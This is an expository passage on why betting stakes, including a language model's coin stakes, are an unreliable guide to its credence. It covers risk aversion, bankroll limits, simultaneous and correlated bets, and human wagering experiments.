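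**Constant relative risk aversion.** Economists often assume that a person's attitude to gambling a given share of their wealth stays the same as they get richer. Marginal utility is then wealth to the power -g, where g is the risk aversion coefficient. Whelan gives the best stake for such a bettor at any price, and at even odds it reduces to

log-odds of p = g × log-odds of q.

A Kelly bettor has g = 1. For a more cautious bettor with g = 2, a 20% stake implies log-odds of 2 × 0.405, or 0.81, which is a credence of 0.69. For a bolder bettor with g = 1/2, the same stake implies a credence of 0.55.

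Whelan shows that the best stake for a bettor with coefficient g is generally not close to the Kelly stake divided by g, though many gamblers believe it is. At even odds, the rule works well for small edges. With g = 2 and a credence of 0.6, the best stake is 10.1%, almost exactly half Kelly. At a credence of 0.99, the best stake is 82%, while half Kelly is 49%. *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* proves that no fixed utility function makes it exactly optimal to always bet a fraction k of the Kelly stake, although a coefficient of g = 1/k comes close when the edge is small. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) found much the same when comparing utility functions at a price of 0.33. Stakes rose linearly with beliefs only under logarithmic utility, but they were nearly linear under most of the other functions when the belief was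 within 10 to 20 percentage points of the price.

**Heavier losses.** Suppose a bettor with logarithmic utility counts the loss of log wealth from a losing bet L times as heavily as a gain. It maximises p ln(1 + f) + L(1 - p) ln(1 - f), and setting the derivative to zero gives

log-odds of p = log-odds of q + ln L.

Caution of this kind adds a constant to the log-odds. With L = 2, a 20% stake implies odds of 2 × 1.5, or 3 to 1, which is a credence of 0.75. The bettor stakes nothing unless p exceeds L/(1 + L), here two thirds. If it can bet on either side, a stake of zero is compatible with any credence from one third to two thirds.

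The same shift appears when money is worth more to the bettor in one outcome than in the other for reasons unrelated to the bet. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a woman who gives her sick husband a 10% chance of recovering. Her bets imply 10% only if money is worth as much to her when he dies as when he recovers. If it is worth twice as much when he recovers, and she otherwise bets like Kelly, her stakes imply 18%. A model that cares about being right, as well as about winning coins, could produce a similar error.

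**Constant absolute risk aversion.** Other bettors might care about the number of coins at risk, whatever their wealth. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, derive the best bets for the matching utility function, 1 - e^(-θ × wealth), where a larger θ means more caution. At even odds,

stake in coins = (log-odds of p)/(2θ).

The formula doesn't include the bankroll, so with θ = 0.001, a bettor with a credence of 0.60 stakes about 200 coins whether it has 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Applying Kelly's formula to those stakes would give credences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. If the bettor has 1,000 coins and can't borrow, it stakes all of them at any credence above 0.88.

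**Risk-neutral and risk-seeking bettors.** As g approaches zero, the bettor becomes the risk-neutral agent described earlier, whose all-or-nothing stakes show only whether its credence is above or below one half. A risk-seeking bettor's stakes reveal even less. If its utility is the square of its wealth, Ferguson and Gilstein's condition implies that it bets everything at even odds whenever its credence is above one quarter, so it would stake all 1,000 coins even on some answers it thinks are probably wrong.

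**Probability weighting.** Some theories of choice let a bettor believe one probability and act on another. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) examines, an agent gives the better outcome a weight r(p) and the worse one 1 - r(p), where r describes its attitude to risk. With logarithmic utility, the agent stakes 2r(p) - 1, so an observer who applies Kelly's formula to the stake gets r(p) instead of p. If r(p) = p², for example, a 20% stake means that p² is 0.6 and the credence is 0.77. Neth shows how an observer could recover both r and p from the agent's preferences, but this takes more than one stake.

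Here is what 200 coins out of 1,000 would mean for several of these bettors.

| Bettor | Calculation for a 20% stake | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion g = 1/2 | odds of 1.5^(1/2) | 0.55 |
| Full Kelly (g = 1) | (1 + 0.2)/2 | 0.60 |
| Relative risk aversion g = 2 | odds of 1.5² | 0.69 |
| Half Kelly | 1/2 + 0.2/(2 × 0.5) | 0.70 |
| Log bettor, losses count double (L = 2) | odds of 2 × 1.5 | 0.75 |
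| Log bettor with weighting r(p) = p² | square root of 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Relative risk aversion g = 4 | odds of 1.5⁴ | 0.84 |
| Quarter Kelly | 1/2 + 0.2/(2 × 0.25) | 0.90 |

Every bettor in the table more cautious than Kelly has a credence above 0.60. So if an observer has good reason to think a model is at least as cautious as a Kelly bettor, the Kelly-implied probability is a lower limit on the model's credence.

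### Why outcomes can't separate caution from miscalibration

The results of the bets can show which row of the table is right only if the model's credences match the frequencies of correct answers. For example, if a model's answers are correct 69% of the time when it stakes 20%, it looks like a bettor with g = 2, but only if its credence in those answers is also 69%. Researchers often can't assume this match, because they are studying the bets to find out whether it exists.

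Let r now stand for the share of answers that turn out right at a given credence p. A common way to describe miscalibration is

log-odds of r = a + c × log-odds of p.

A calibrated model has a = 0 and c = 1. If c is below one, its credences are too extreme, and the model is overconfident. If c is above one, it is underconfident. Now suppose that the model has relative risk aversion g and gives losses an extra weight L, so that the log-odds of p are g times the log-odds of q, plus ln L. Substituting gives

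log-odds of r = (a + c ln L) + cg × log-odds of q.

A researcher who has the stakes and the outcomes can fit this line by logistic regression, with each answer marked right or wrong. The slope estimates the product cg, and the intercept estimates a + c ln L. Nothing in the data divides the slope into risk aversion and miscalibration. These three bettors have identical records:

| Bettor | Credence at a 20% stake | Credence at a 60% stake | Right at a 20% stake | Right at a 60% stake |
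|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Kelly bettor (g = 1, c = 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 60% | 80% |
| Cautious and overconfident (g = 2, c = 1/2) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 60% | 80% |
| Bold and underconfident (g = 1/2, c = 2) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 60% | 80% |

All three bettors have a slope of one, which a researcher could easily take as proof that the model is calibrated and follows the Kelly rule. But the second bettor is badly overconfident, and its cautious betting hides this.

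Stakes and outcomes can show at most how often the model is right at each size of stake. Any utility function under which higher credences lead to higher stakes assigns a credence to each stake, and some pattern of miscalibration will always connect those credences to the observed frequencies. Every such utility function therefore fits the data equally well, and neither collecting more bets nor replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve can tell them apart. This matters only to someone who wants the model's credence, since the fitted curve already shows how often the model is right.

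Economists encountered this problem in racetrack betting, where bettors put too much money on long shots and too little on favourites. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) studied 6.4 million horse starts in the United States and found that bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. Bettors may know the real probabilities and enjoy risk, or they may be indifferent to risk and overestimate small chances. Snowberg and Wolfers show that either explanation can perfectly fit the prices of simple bets on the winner.

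To separate the two explanations, they looked at more complicated bets on the same races, such as the exacta, in which the bettor has to name the first two horses in order. Using only the simple bets, they estimated a utility function under one explanation and a set of distorted probabilities under the other, then used each to predict the exacta prices. For example, simple bets on horses at odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1 all lose about 18%. If bettors misjudge probabilities, exactas on a 4 to 1 horse and a 9 to 1 horse should bring similar returns in either order. If bettors enjoy risk, the exacta with the 9 to 1 horse in front should do worse, because it is the riskier bet. The predictions based on misjudged probabilities were closer to the actual prices.

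Snowberg and Wolfers compared two extreme cases, a taste for risk and distorted beliefs, but a real bettor could easily have both. Their method worked because it added a second kind of bet, for which the two explanations predicted different results. With a language model, a researcher can add bets where the model is told its chance of winning. These bets show the model's attitude to risk separately from its confidence in its own answers.

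## How do bankrolls, stake limits and other open bets distort the reading?

Even if bets with known chances have shown that a model has exactly logarithmic utility, Kelly's formula can still give the wrong probability when applied to its stakes. The formula also requires the right bankroll, a free choice of stake and no other bets that affect this one.

### Money outside the game

A log bettor has 100 coins in a betting game and 900 elsewhere, and its credence is 0.54. Under Kelly's rule, it stakes 8% of its total wealth, or 80 coins. An observer who knows only about the 100 coins calculates a stake fraction of 80% and a Kelly-implied probability of 0.90.

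The observer's estimate is ten times as far from one half as the bettor's credence, because the bettor's wealth is ten times the money in the game. The bettor also can't stake more than the money in the game. At any credence of 0.55 or higher, this bettor stakes all 100 coins, so the observer would read both 0.55 and 0.99 as certainty.

In an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, people bet repeatedly on a coin of known bias. Many staked more than the Kelly share of their game money, and some staked all of it. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, defends these players by taking into account their wealth outside the game. If a player with logarithmic utility has $25 in the game and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, another $100 in the bank is enough to justify staking the whole $25 on a single flip. With hundreds of flips to come, the same player should hold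 some money back, because going broke would end a very profitable game.

It is unclear what counts as outside wealth when a model bets invented coins. If the prompt describes the model as a trader with savings, the savings might count. If the model bets on behalf of a user, the user's other money probably should. A researcher might also give the model a fresh 1,000 coins for each of 50 questions. If the model's utility depends on its total, the other 49,000 coins are outside wealth for every question, and a log bettor would stake all 1,000 at a credence of about 0.51. A fresh bankroll for each question may therefore be the design most exposed to this problem, even though it looks like the cleanest. The coins might also add very little to the model's utility compared with giving a good answer, which would make it almost indifferent to risking them.

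Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, develop two kinds of method for people whose wealth the observer can't see. One kind requires a bounded utility function, which rules out log utility. The other infers the person's wealth from earlier choices. For a log bettor, one bet with a known chance of winning would be enough to infer it. If the model stakes 80 coins at even odds on heads, and heads has a 54% chance, its wealth is 80 divided by the edge of 0.08, or 1,000 coins. This helps only if the model uses the same wealth to size bets on its own answers.

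Outside wealth can also depend on the answer itself. Suppose a model with 1,000 coins will get a bonus of 200 if its answer is right, whether or not it bets. At even odds, a log bettor chooses the stake at which

p/(1 - p) = (wealth if right)/(wealth if wrong).

With a credence of 0.6, the left side is 1.5. The best stake is 120 coins, because 1,320/880 is also 1.5, and Kelly's formula converts that stake to a credence of 0.56. At any credence below about 0.545, the model should bet against its own answer to hedge against missing the bonus. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), shows that such interests in the event can also distort probabilities obtained from lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. A model that expects credit for correct answers could have such an interest in every question it bets on.

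### Caps and compulsory bets

A stake at the maximum gives only a lower limit on the model's credence. Suppose the maximum is 250 coins out of 1,000, and a model has a credence of 0.6 in half its answers and 0.9 in the other half. It stakes 200 coins on each answer in the first half and 250 on each in the second. The implied probabilities average 61%, although its credences average 75%. A researcher could easily conclude that the model barely distinguishes its good answers from its doubtful ones. On a prediction market, a shortage of people willing to take the other side has the same effect as a maximum stake.

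If the rules require a minimum stake of 50 coins, a model that stakes 50 could hold any probability from zero to 52.5%. The error from treating that stake as a free choice grows as the bankroll shrinks. If the model has 60 coins left, the minimum is 83% of its bankroll, which Kelly's formula converts to a probability of 92%.

Some minimum stakes also affect the bets that the player sizes freely. Thorp describes blackjack players who have to make small "waiting bets" on bad hands to keep their seat for the good ones. Suppose half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and half have a 49% chance. If the waiting bets have a fixed size, the best stake on a good hand is still 2% of the bankroll. If each waiting bet must be a third of the stake on a good hand, raising that stake also raises the expected loss on bad hands, and the best stake falls to 1.2%.

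### Several bets at once

Suppose a log bettor makes two independent even-odds bets at the same time, each with a credence of p. By symmetry it stakes the same fraction, f, on both. It wins both with probability p² and loses both with probability (1 - p)². If it wins one and loses the other, its bankroll doesn't change. The expected logarithm of its wealth therefore changes by

p² ln(1 + 2f) + (1 - p)² ln(1 - 2f).

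Setting the derivative to zero gives

p²(1 - 2f) = (1 - p)²(1 + 2f).

Writing u for the edge, 2p - 1, and solving for f gives

f = u/(1 + u²).

At p = 0.8 the edge is 0.6, so the bettor stakes 0.6/1.36, or 44% of its bankroll, on each bet instead of 60%. An observer who looks at only one of the two stakes infers a probability of 0.72. Even a bettor who is certain of both answers can stake only half its bankroll on each, from which the observer would infer 0.75.

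When the two credences differ, the weaker bet shrinks more. Thorp's solution for credences of 0.6 and 0.9 is to stake 7.4% and 78.8%, where separate bets would get 20% and 80%. The readings are 0.54 and 0.89. An observer who sees both stakes can undo this exactly, because Thorp's equations rearrange to

(1 + f₁ + f₂)/(1 - f₁ - f₂) = (odds on answer 1) × (odds on answer 2),

(1 + f₁ - f₂)/(1 - f₁ + f₂) = (odds on answer 1)/(odds on answer 2).

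For two stakes of 44.1%, the first line gives 16 and the second gives 1. The bettor's odds on each answer are therefore 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

When edges are small, other open bets hardly change the best stake. At even odds and a credence of 0.55, the best stake is 9.9% of the bankroll on each of two simultaneous bets, compared with 10% on a single bet. *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* (Long, 2026) proves that at even odds the other bets shrink a small stake by a proportion roughly equal to the sum of their squared edges. This explains why the best stakes calculated in *Algorithms for optimal allocation of bets on many simultaneous events* (Whitrow, 2007) were nearly proportional to what Kelly's rule recommends for each bet alone.

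Long also covers parlays, combined bets that pay only if every part wins. If a log bettor gives each of two answers a probability of 0.8 and can bet on them in a parlay, it puts 36% of its bankroll on the parlay and 24% on each single bet. Reading the probability from one single bet alone gives 0.62. Adding the parlay stake to the single bet on the first answer gives 60% of the bankroll, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.8.

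Credences are much harder to read from stakes when the bettor bets on many questions at once. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang, 2008) considers M identical, independent bets at even odds. Each stake must stay below 1/M of the bankroll, however high the credence, because the bettor might lose every bet. With ten questions and a credence of 0.6 in each answer, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 10,000, so a log bettor stakes about 99.9% of its bankroll, or just under 10% per question. It also stakes just under 10% per question if its credence in each answer is 0.9, so in both cases a reader who treats each stake as a single bet would infer a credence of about 55%.

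No exact formula exists for five or more such bets, and approximations can fail badly. Medo and colleagues give an approximation that simplifies to u/(1 + (M - 1)u²) and is meant for cases where the total stake is small. Applied to the ten questions at 0.6, it gives a stake of 14.7% on each, or 147% of the bankroll in total. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) gives more examples of how approximations of this type fail.

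Calculating the exact best stakes for several open bets requires considering every combination of wins and losses. Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, put the practical limit for doing this directly at about 24 bets, which have nearly 17 million combinations. Their method handles hundreds of independent bets. A language model that names 50 stakes in a single reply, without running any code, has almost certainly used a shortcut, and an observer would have to know that shortcut to work backward from the stakes to the model's probabilities.

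### A shared budget

Researchers might also give a model one budget to spread over several questions. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) treats Kelly betting in general as a problem of dividing a fixed budget, with cash as one of the options. When the budget is small, the earlier approximation for the growth rate shows what the stakes reveal. If bet i has an edge of uᵢ and a stake of fᵢ, and the edges are small enough to ignore their products, expected log growth is close to the sum over all bets of

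uᵢfᵢ - fᵢ²/2.

If the stakes can't add up to more than the budget, the best choice is

fᵢ = uᵢ - λ,

or zero where the edge is below λ. Economists call λ a shadow price. It is the growth that the bettor would gain per unit of extra budget, and it is the same for every bet. If the bettor has budget to spare, λ is zero and the ordinary Kelly stakes return.

Suppose two models each have 1,000 coins but may stake at most 200 in total on four questions, and the second model is five percentage points more confident about each one.

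| Question | First model's credence | Second model's credence | Stake of either model | Kelly-implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 107 | 55.3% |
| B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 67 | 53.3% |
| C | 0.56 | 0.61 | 27 | 51.3% |
| D | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0 | 50% |

In this approximation the two models stake identical amounts, and their exact stakes differ by only a few coins. The shadow price λ is 0.093 for the first model and 0.193 for the second. An observer can rank the answers and see that A is about two percentage points more likely than B, but can't tell how likely either is. If the instructions require the model to spend the whole budget, λ may be negative, which would make the readings too high.

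### Bets that win or lose together

Correlation between bets can push the reading in either direction. Thorp works out the best stakes for two equally good even-odds bets whose results are linked. For a credence of 0.6 in each, they are:

| How the two bets are related | Stake on each | Kelly-implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| They always win or lose together | 10% | 55% |
| They are independent | 19.2% | 59.6% |
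| They never both lose | 50% | 75% |

The top row could describe one question that appears twice in different words. The bottom row could describe two bets on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100, one that it is at most 60 and one that it is at least 41. Each bet has a 60% chance of winning and at least one must win, so the model can stake everything without risk.

Whelan shows that a bettor may rationally back an outcome at a price it thinks is too high, as insurance for a bet on a rival outcome. Suppose three candidates are running for an office, and contracts on them cost 0.50, 0.30 and 0.24. The model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. If it can only buy contracts, its best plan with 1,000 coins is to spend 650 on the first candidate and 250 on the second. The second bet has a negative expected return, but it pays out if the second candidate wins, which is the most likely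 way for the model to lose the 650. Read alone, the 250-coin stake implies that the model gives the second candidate a 47.5% chance of winning, rather than 28%.

### Bets already placed

Earlier bets on the same event cause a similar problem. In Proebsting's paradox, an example that the computer scientist Todd Proebsting sent to Thorp, a bettor has a credence of one half in an event and a bookmaker offers 2 to 1. Following Kelly's rule, the bettor stakes 25% of its bankroll. The bookmaker then improves the odds to 5 to 1, and the bettor, whose credence hasn't changed, stakes a further 22.5% of the original bankroll, for a total of 47.5%. If the bookmaker had offered 5 to 1 from the start, the bettor would have staked only 40%, so it seems to bet more because it placed some of its money at worse odds.

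According to Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, a bettor with an open bet effectively loses wealth when better odds become available on the same event. Suppose the bettor has 1,000 coins and has put 250 of them on the event at 2 to 1. Once 5 to 1 is available, that bet has a market value of -125 coins, because someone would have to be paid 125 coins to take it over. The bettor is then in the same position as someone with 875 coins who stakes 40% of them at 5 to 1, which would leave 525 after a loss. Zambrano proves that the same thing happens with fractional Kelly and with any smooth utility function under which extra money matters less to richer people. As Thorp showed, a bookmaker who keeps doubling the odds can lead a Kelly bettor to stake its entire wealth on an event that it still thinks has a 50% chance.

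An observer has several ways to misread the second stake. As a share of the original bankroll at 5 to 1, it implies 35%. As a share of the 750 coins still in hand, it implies 42%. Treating the combined 475 coins as one bet at 5 to 1 gives 56%. The correct method compares the bettor's total wealth after a win and after a loss. At odds of b to 1,

p/(1 - p) = (wealth if right)/(b × wealth if wrong).

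The bettor will have 2,625 coins if it is right and 525 if it is wrong, a ratio of 5. Dividing that ratio by the odds of 5 gives 1, so the credence is one half.

Small updates on a prediction market are easy to misread for the same reason. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) derives the Kelly rule for someone who already holds bets, in which each new bet adjusts the whole position. Suppose a model with 1,000 coins and a credence of 0.70 spends 400 coins on contracts at 0.50. A day later the price is the same and its credence has risen to 0.75. The Kelly stake is now 500 coins, so the model adds 100. That is a sixth of its remaining cash, and an observer who saw only this trade would infer a credence of about 0.58. If the model's credence had fallen to 0.60 instead, it would have sold some contracts, and the same observer might think it now considered the claim unlikely.

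A bettor who expects better odds to come has a reason to wait. If Proebsting's bettor had thought there was a 50% chance of a 5 to 1 offer later, its best stake at 2 to 1 would have been zero. Someone using Kelly's formula to read that stake would infer a credence of one third or less.

### Later bets, targets and deadlines

As Ferguson proved, a log bettor can usually ignore later bets when choosing its stake if each bet settles before the next one starts. The logarithm of its final wealth is the logarithm of its wealth after this bet plus the growth from later bets. Its later stakes are percentages of its bankroll, so they bring the same growth whether it has 800 coins or 1,200. Winning this bet may be a sign of better bets to come, but the size of the current stake doesn't change how good they are.

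Most other utility functions don't separate in this way. For example, a bettor with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 might face two questions on the same subject, and be able to bet on either side of each at even odds. Its credence in its first answer is 0.5. Its credence in its second will be 0.8 if the first is right and 0.5 if the first is wrong. A log bettor would stake nothing on the first question, but this more cautious bettor should bet about 2.6% of its bankroll against its own answer. The bet insures it against learning that it is bad at the subject and has no profitable bet on the second question.

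Fixed limits and outside wealth force even a log bettor to plan ahead, because its stakes no longer scale with its bankroll. Limits on the prize can also change the last bet. Suppose a log bettor has 200 coins and a credence of 0.8, and the organiser pays out no more than 250 coins at the end. The bettor would normally stake 120 coins, but it stakes only 50 because it can't keep any winnings beyond that, and the reading falls from 0.8 to 0.625.

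Michael James on Money's *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (2016) discusses Haghani and Dewey's game with a known $250 cap, exactly 300 bets and a player who values every dollar equally. Under these conditions, the best strategy doesn't depend on how biased the coin is. On the last flip, for example, a player with less than $125 should stake everything, and a player with more should stake just enough to reach $250, whether the coin favours them 51% or 90% of the time.

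An all-or-nothing target distorts the reading even more. If a model has 1,000 coins and one bet left, and has been told that it succeeds only if it finishes with 2,000, it should stake everything even at a credence of 0.3. The Kelly-implied probability from that stake would be 100%.

### What to record

To work backward from a stake, an observer has to know what the bettor would own after a win and after a loss, and which other stakes it could have chosen. For each bet, this means recording:

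- the bankroll before the bet, whether it carries over to the next question, and any money outside the game that the prompt mentions;
- the minimum and maximum stake, the smallest unit allowed and any budget shared between questions;
- all open bets, including earlier ones on the same claim, and whether the model saw the questions together or one at a time;
- the odds on each side at the moment of the bet;
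- the goal in the instructions, including any target, prize cap, reward for correct answers and number of bets remaining.

If the model keeps track of its own balance, the record should include the balance it used as well as the true one.

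## Do people's wagers reveal what they believe?

People make a good test of this inference because researchers can tell them the exact chance of winning and then ask whether they believed it. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side at even odds, and had time for about 300 flips. They kept their final balance, up to a $250 cap that they learned about only if a winning bet would take them to it.

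In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% (the Kelly share) of their money on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the maximum payout. Only 21% of the real players reached it or came close, and 28% went broke.

The average stake was 15% of the balance. On heads, a stake of that size implies a probability of 57.5%, close to the coin's actual 60%, but some individual stakes imply probabilities that make no sense for this coin. The table converts examples of the kinds of bets players made into probabilities, with invented amounts for the smaller bets.

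| Bet | Kelly-implied probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Whole balance on heads | 100% |
| $1 on heads with a balance of $25 | 52% |
| $1 on heads with a balance of $100 | 50.5% |
| 10% of the balance on tails | 45% |
| Whole balance on tails | 0% |

Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, and some of them chose tails. Others made small bets of constant size, so their implied probability moved towards one half whenever they got richer. Quite a few favored raising their bets after a loss. Suppose such a player starts with $25, bets $2 on heads and doubles the bet after each loss. After three losses the player has $11 left, can't afford the next bet of $16, and bets it all. The implied probability of heads rises from 54% to 59%, 71% and finally 100%, although the coin is the same and landed tails on the first three flips.

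Money outside the game could justify some of the large stakes, as Viswanathan argued, and the maximum payout could justify small stakes late in the game. Neither explains the bets on tails. A bet on tails offers the same prizes as an equal bet on heads but a smaller chance of winning, so nobody who wants more money should choose it, however they feel about risk. Yet 41 of the 61 players bet on tails at some point, and 29 did so more than five times. Of those who answered a question about the 60% bias afterwards, 75% said they believed it was real.

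The 13 players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so right after a run of heads. They may have thought that tails was due. If so, their bets revealed a mistaken belief about the next flip, which asking them about the coin's overall bias would not have uncovered.

### Stakes that barely follow the odds

Haghani and Dewey's coin always had the same bias, so their experiment couldn't show whether people stake more when their chances are better. In *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, Atanasov, Dana and colleagues (2019) varied the chance of heads and displayed it on the screen next to the player's balance. Over 6,148 bets by 103 people, stakes rose by only 0.24 percentage points of the balance for each extra point of edge, compared with one point for a Kelly bettor. An adjusted estimate was 0.15. At 0.24, moving from a 55% coin to a 75% coin adds about 10 percentage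 points to the stake, while a Kelly bettor would add 40. The probabilities implied by those stakes differ by only about 5 points, although the real ones differ by 20.

People also staked a smaller share of their balance as it grew, so their implied probabilities fell even when the coin was no worse.

A single risk aversion coefficient can't correct for this. On economists' standard scale, Atanasov and colleagues found that people's stakes at low edges fit a coefficient between about 0.4 and 0.7, which means bolder betting than Kelly. At high edges, the coefficient was about 1 or more. An observer who estimated the coefficient from one set of coins would misread the bets on the other.

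Part of the explanation may be that people think about the chance of winning rather than the edge. On average, a bet on a 60% coin is twice as profitable as a bet on a 55% coin, and a bet on a 70% coin is four times as profitable. People underestimated these differences when Atanasov and colleagues asked about them. The researchers estimated that distorted weighting of probabilities could account for less than half of the effect.

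Another 109 people saw both their chance of winning and the Kelly stake, in cents, before every flip. Their stakes rose by 0.68 points for each point of edge, so they still varied only about two thirds as much as the recommended stakes.

### Betting on one's own answers

Psychologists have also used bets to find out how sure people are of their own answers, which is closer to the problem of reading a model's stakes. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey introduced a method called post-decision wagering in 2007. A person answers a question, then makes a low or high bet, at even odds, that the answer is right. Anyone who thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong can expect to win more by betting high. The researchers therefore took low bets on correct answers as evidence that people were unaware of what they knew.

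Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes an experiment with GY, a man who lost part of his sight through brain damage in a car accident. GY insisted he was only guessing about things in the blind area, but he could tell whether a faint pattern was there 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. He bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. In another experiment, people memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They were right 81% of the time, but they bet high on only 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones.

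Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, sees two advantages in having people bet rather than asking them how confident they are. Money gives them a reason to reveal what they know, and nobody has to interpret a word like "confident", which means different things to different people.

But money also gives people something to lose. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher pointed out that a person who is guessing has an expected profit of zero from either bet, so expected winnings don't explain why guessers would bet low. A dislike of losses does explain this, and would also make people bet low on answers they think are probably right. If GY had counted losses twice as heavily as gains, he would have needed a credence above two thirds to bet high, so knowing that he was right 70% of the time would have given him only a slight reason to do so. He would have bet low on any trial where the pattern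 seemed a little fainter than usual.

Colin Clifford and colleagues reproduced GY's behaviour with a model in which the answer and the bet depend on the same sensory evidence. Persaud replied that if GY used the same evidence for both, he used it well when answering but badly when betting, which is hard to explain unless he was unaware of the evidence. This reply doesn't address the point about losses, because a person who minds losing more than they enjoy winning makes no mistake by betting low.

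Persaud makes a better argument by suggesting that researchers compare the same person under different conditions. GY bet high when he consciously saw the pattern, so he wasn't simply averse to high bets. But even a very loss-averse person bets high when nearly certain, so this comparison is convincing only if GY was right about equally often in both conditions.

Anil Seth objected for a different reason. As the title *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* indicates, he thinks bets measure what people think about their own answers, not what they consciously see. Someone who wants to infer credences can accept this, because they are looking for a person's opinion of their own answer.

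### What happens when the payoffs change

*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) tested the role of losses by varying the size of the high bet. Thirteen people each completed 2,880 trials, in which they judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word and bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they recognised words equally well. Fleming and Dolan point out that an experimenter could make GY's 48% look like more awareness or less just by changing the size of the bet.

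In the model that best fitted participants' choices, losses counted 2.74 times as heavily as gains on average, and the imbalance grew with the amount at stake. By this estimate, a typical participant had to be at least about 73% confident to place a high bet.

*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared bets with stated confidence. Two groups of students did the task with letter strings and were about equally accurate. One group bet one or two sweets on each answer, and the other said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The betting group bet one sweet 63% of the time, while the other group said they were guessing 46% of the time.

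Dienes and Seth also asked students what they would pay for lottery tickets, to measure risk aversion. Among students who bet sweets, the bets of the more risk-averse were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.52. Dienes and Seth found no significant correlation among students who stated their confidence in words.

A third group of students could win sweets but not lose any. After each answer, they shuffled two cards, one of which was worth a sweet, and picked one. They then bet on either their answer or the card, and won a sweet if the bet succeeded. A student who wants sweets should choose whichever is more likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk. This group bet on the card only 28% of the time, even though the instructions told them to choose it if they had no preference. Their risk aversion made no detectable difference. So in the same kind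 of task, with students from the same university, the share of low-confidence responses was 63%, 46% or 28%, depending on how the researchers measured it.

Another approach is to measure each person's caution and then allow for it. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues (2012), in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making*, tried this with 36 students. In one task, the students drew cards from four decks, bet $25 or $50 of play money on each card, and had to work out which decks were good. In the other, they made similar bets but were shown the probabilities. In one version of the experiment, students always bet high when the screen showed a 70% chance that the deck was good, but they bet high less than 65% of the time when the cards they had seen justified the same probability.

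Wang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion explains only part of the low betting and that people can choose well without being fully aware of why. The students may also have learned more slowly than the ideal learner in the researchers' calculations, so that their credence really was below 70%. In that case, allowing for caution would have correctly revealed the lower credence. A bigger problem for such corrections is that students' risk aversion when they were told the probabilities was uncorrelated with their risk aversion when they had to judge the decks themselves, although it was fairly consistent between easier and harder versions of each task.

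### Higher bets go with better answers

Even so, people in these experiments were right more often when they bet high. The table includes *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious* (Mealor and Dienes, 2012), which repeated the version without losses but had a computer make the random draw. The figures for the 2007 experiment are approximate and were calculated from the accuracy and betting rates given earlier.

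| Letter-string experiment | Right after a low bet, or when betting on chance | Right after a high bet, or when betting on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 experiment, low or high bet | 78% | 86% |
| Dienes and Seth, bets and stated confidence combined | 60% | 73% |
| Dienes and Seth, answer or card | 58% | 75% |
| Mealor and Dienes, answer or random draw | 60% | 73% |

Bets rank in the same order of accuracy in every row, but the percentages differ. Low bets in the 2007 experiment were right about 78% of the time, more often than high bets in any of the other experiments. Someone who used the accuracy of low bets in one of these experiments to predict it in another would be badly wrong.

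In the last two rows, people who chose the random draw showed that they trusted their answer no more than a coin toss. An observer could correctly infer that they were about 50% confident and still underestimate how often they were right.

Atanasov and colleagues' players staked more on better coins, but the increase was much too small. In studies that Dienes and Seth cite, rhesus monkeys also bet more tokens on answers that turned out to be right, but they still beat chance when they bet the minimum.

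On average, people bet more when they are more confident, but some conditions can weaken or reverse this pattern. Fleming and Dolan found that on the hardest words, people's bets separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well when the high bet was £10 as when it was £1. A player who doubles the stake after every loss bets most after a run of losses, whatever the chances on the next flip.

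Comparing different people's bets is riskier still. The weight that Fleming and Dolan's participants gave to losses ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. By the rough calculation used above, the least loss-averse participant would bet high once their credence reached about 66%, and the most loss-averse only once it reached about 82%. If the least loss-averse participant had a credence of 70% and the most loss-averse had a credence of 80%, the less confident person would make the larger bet.

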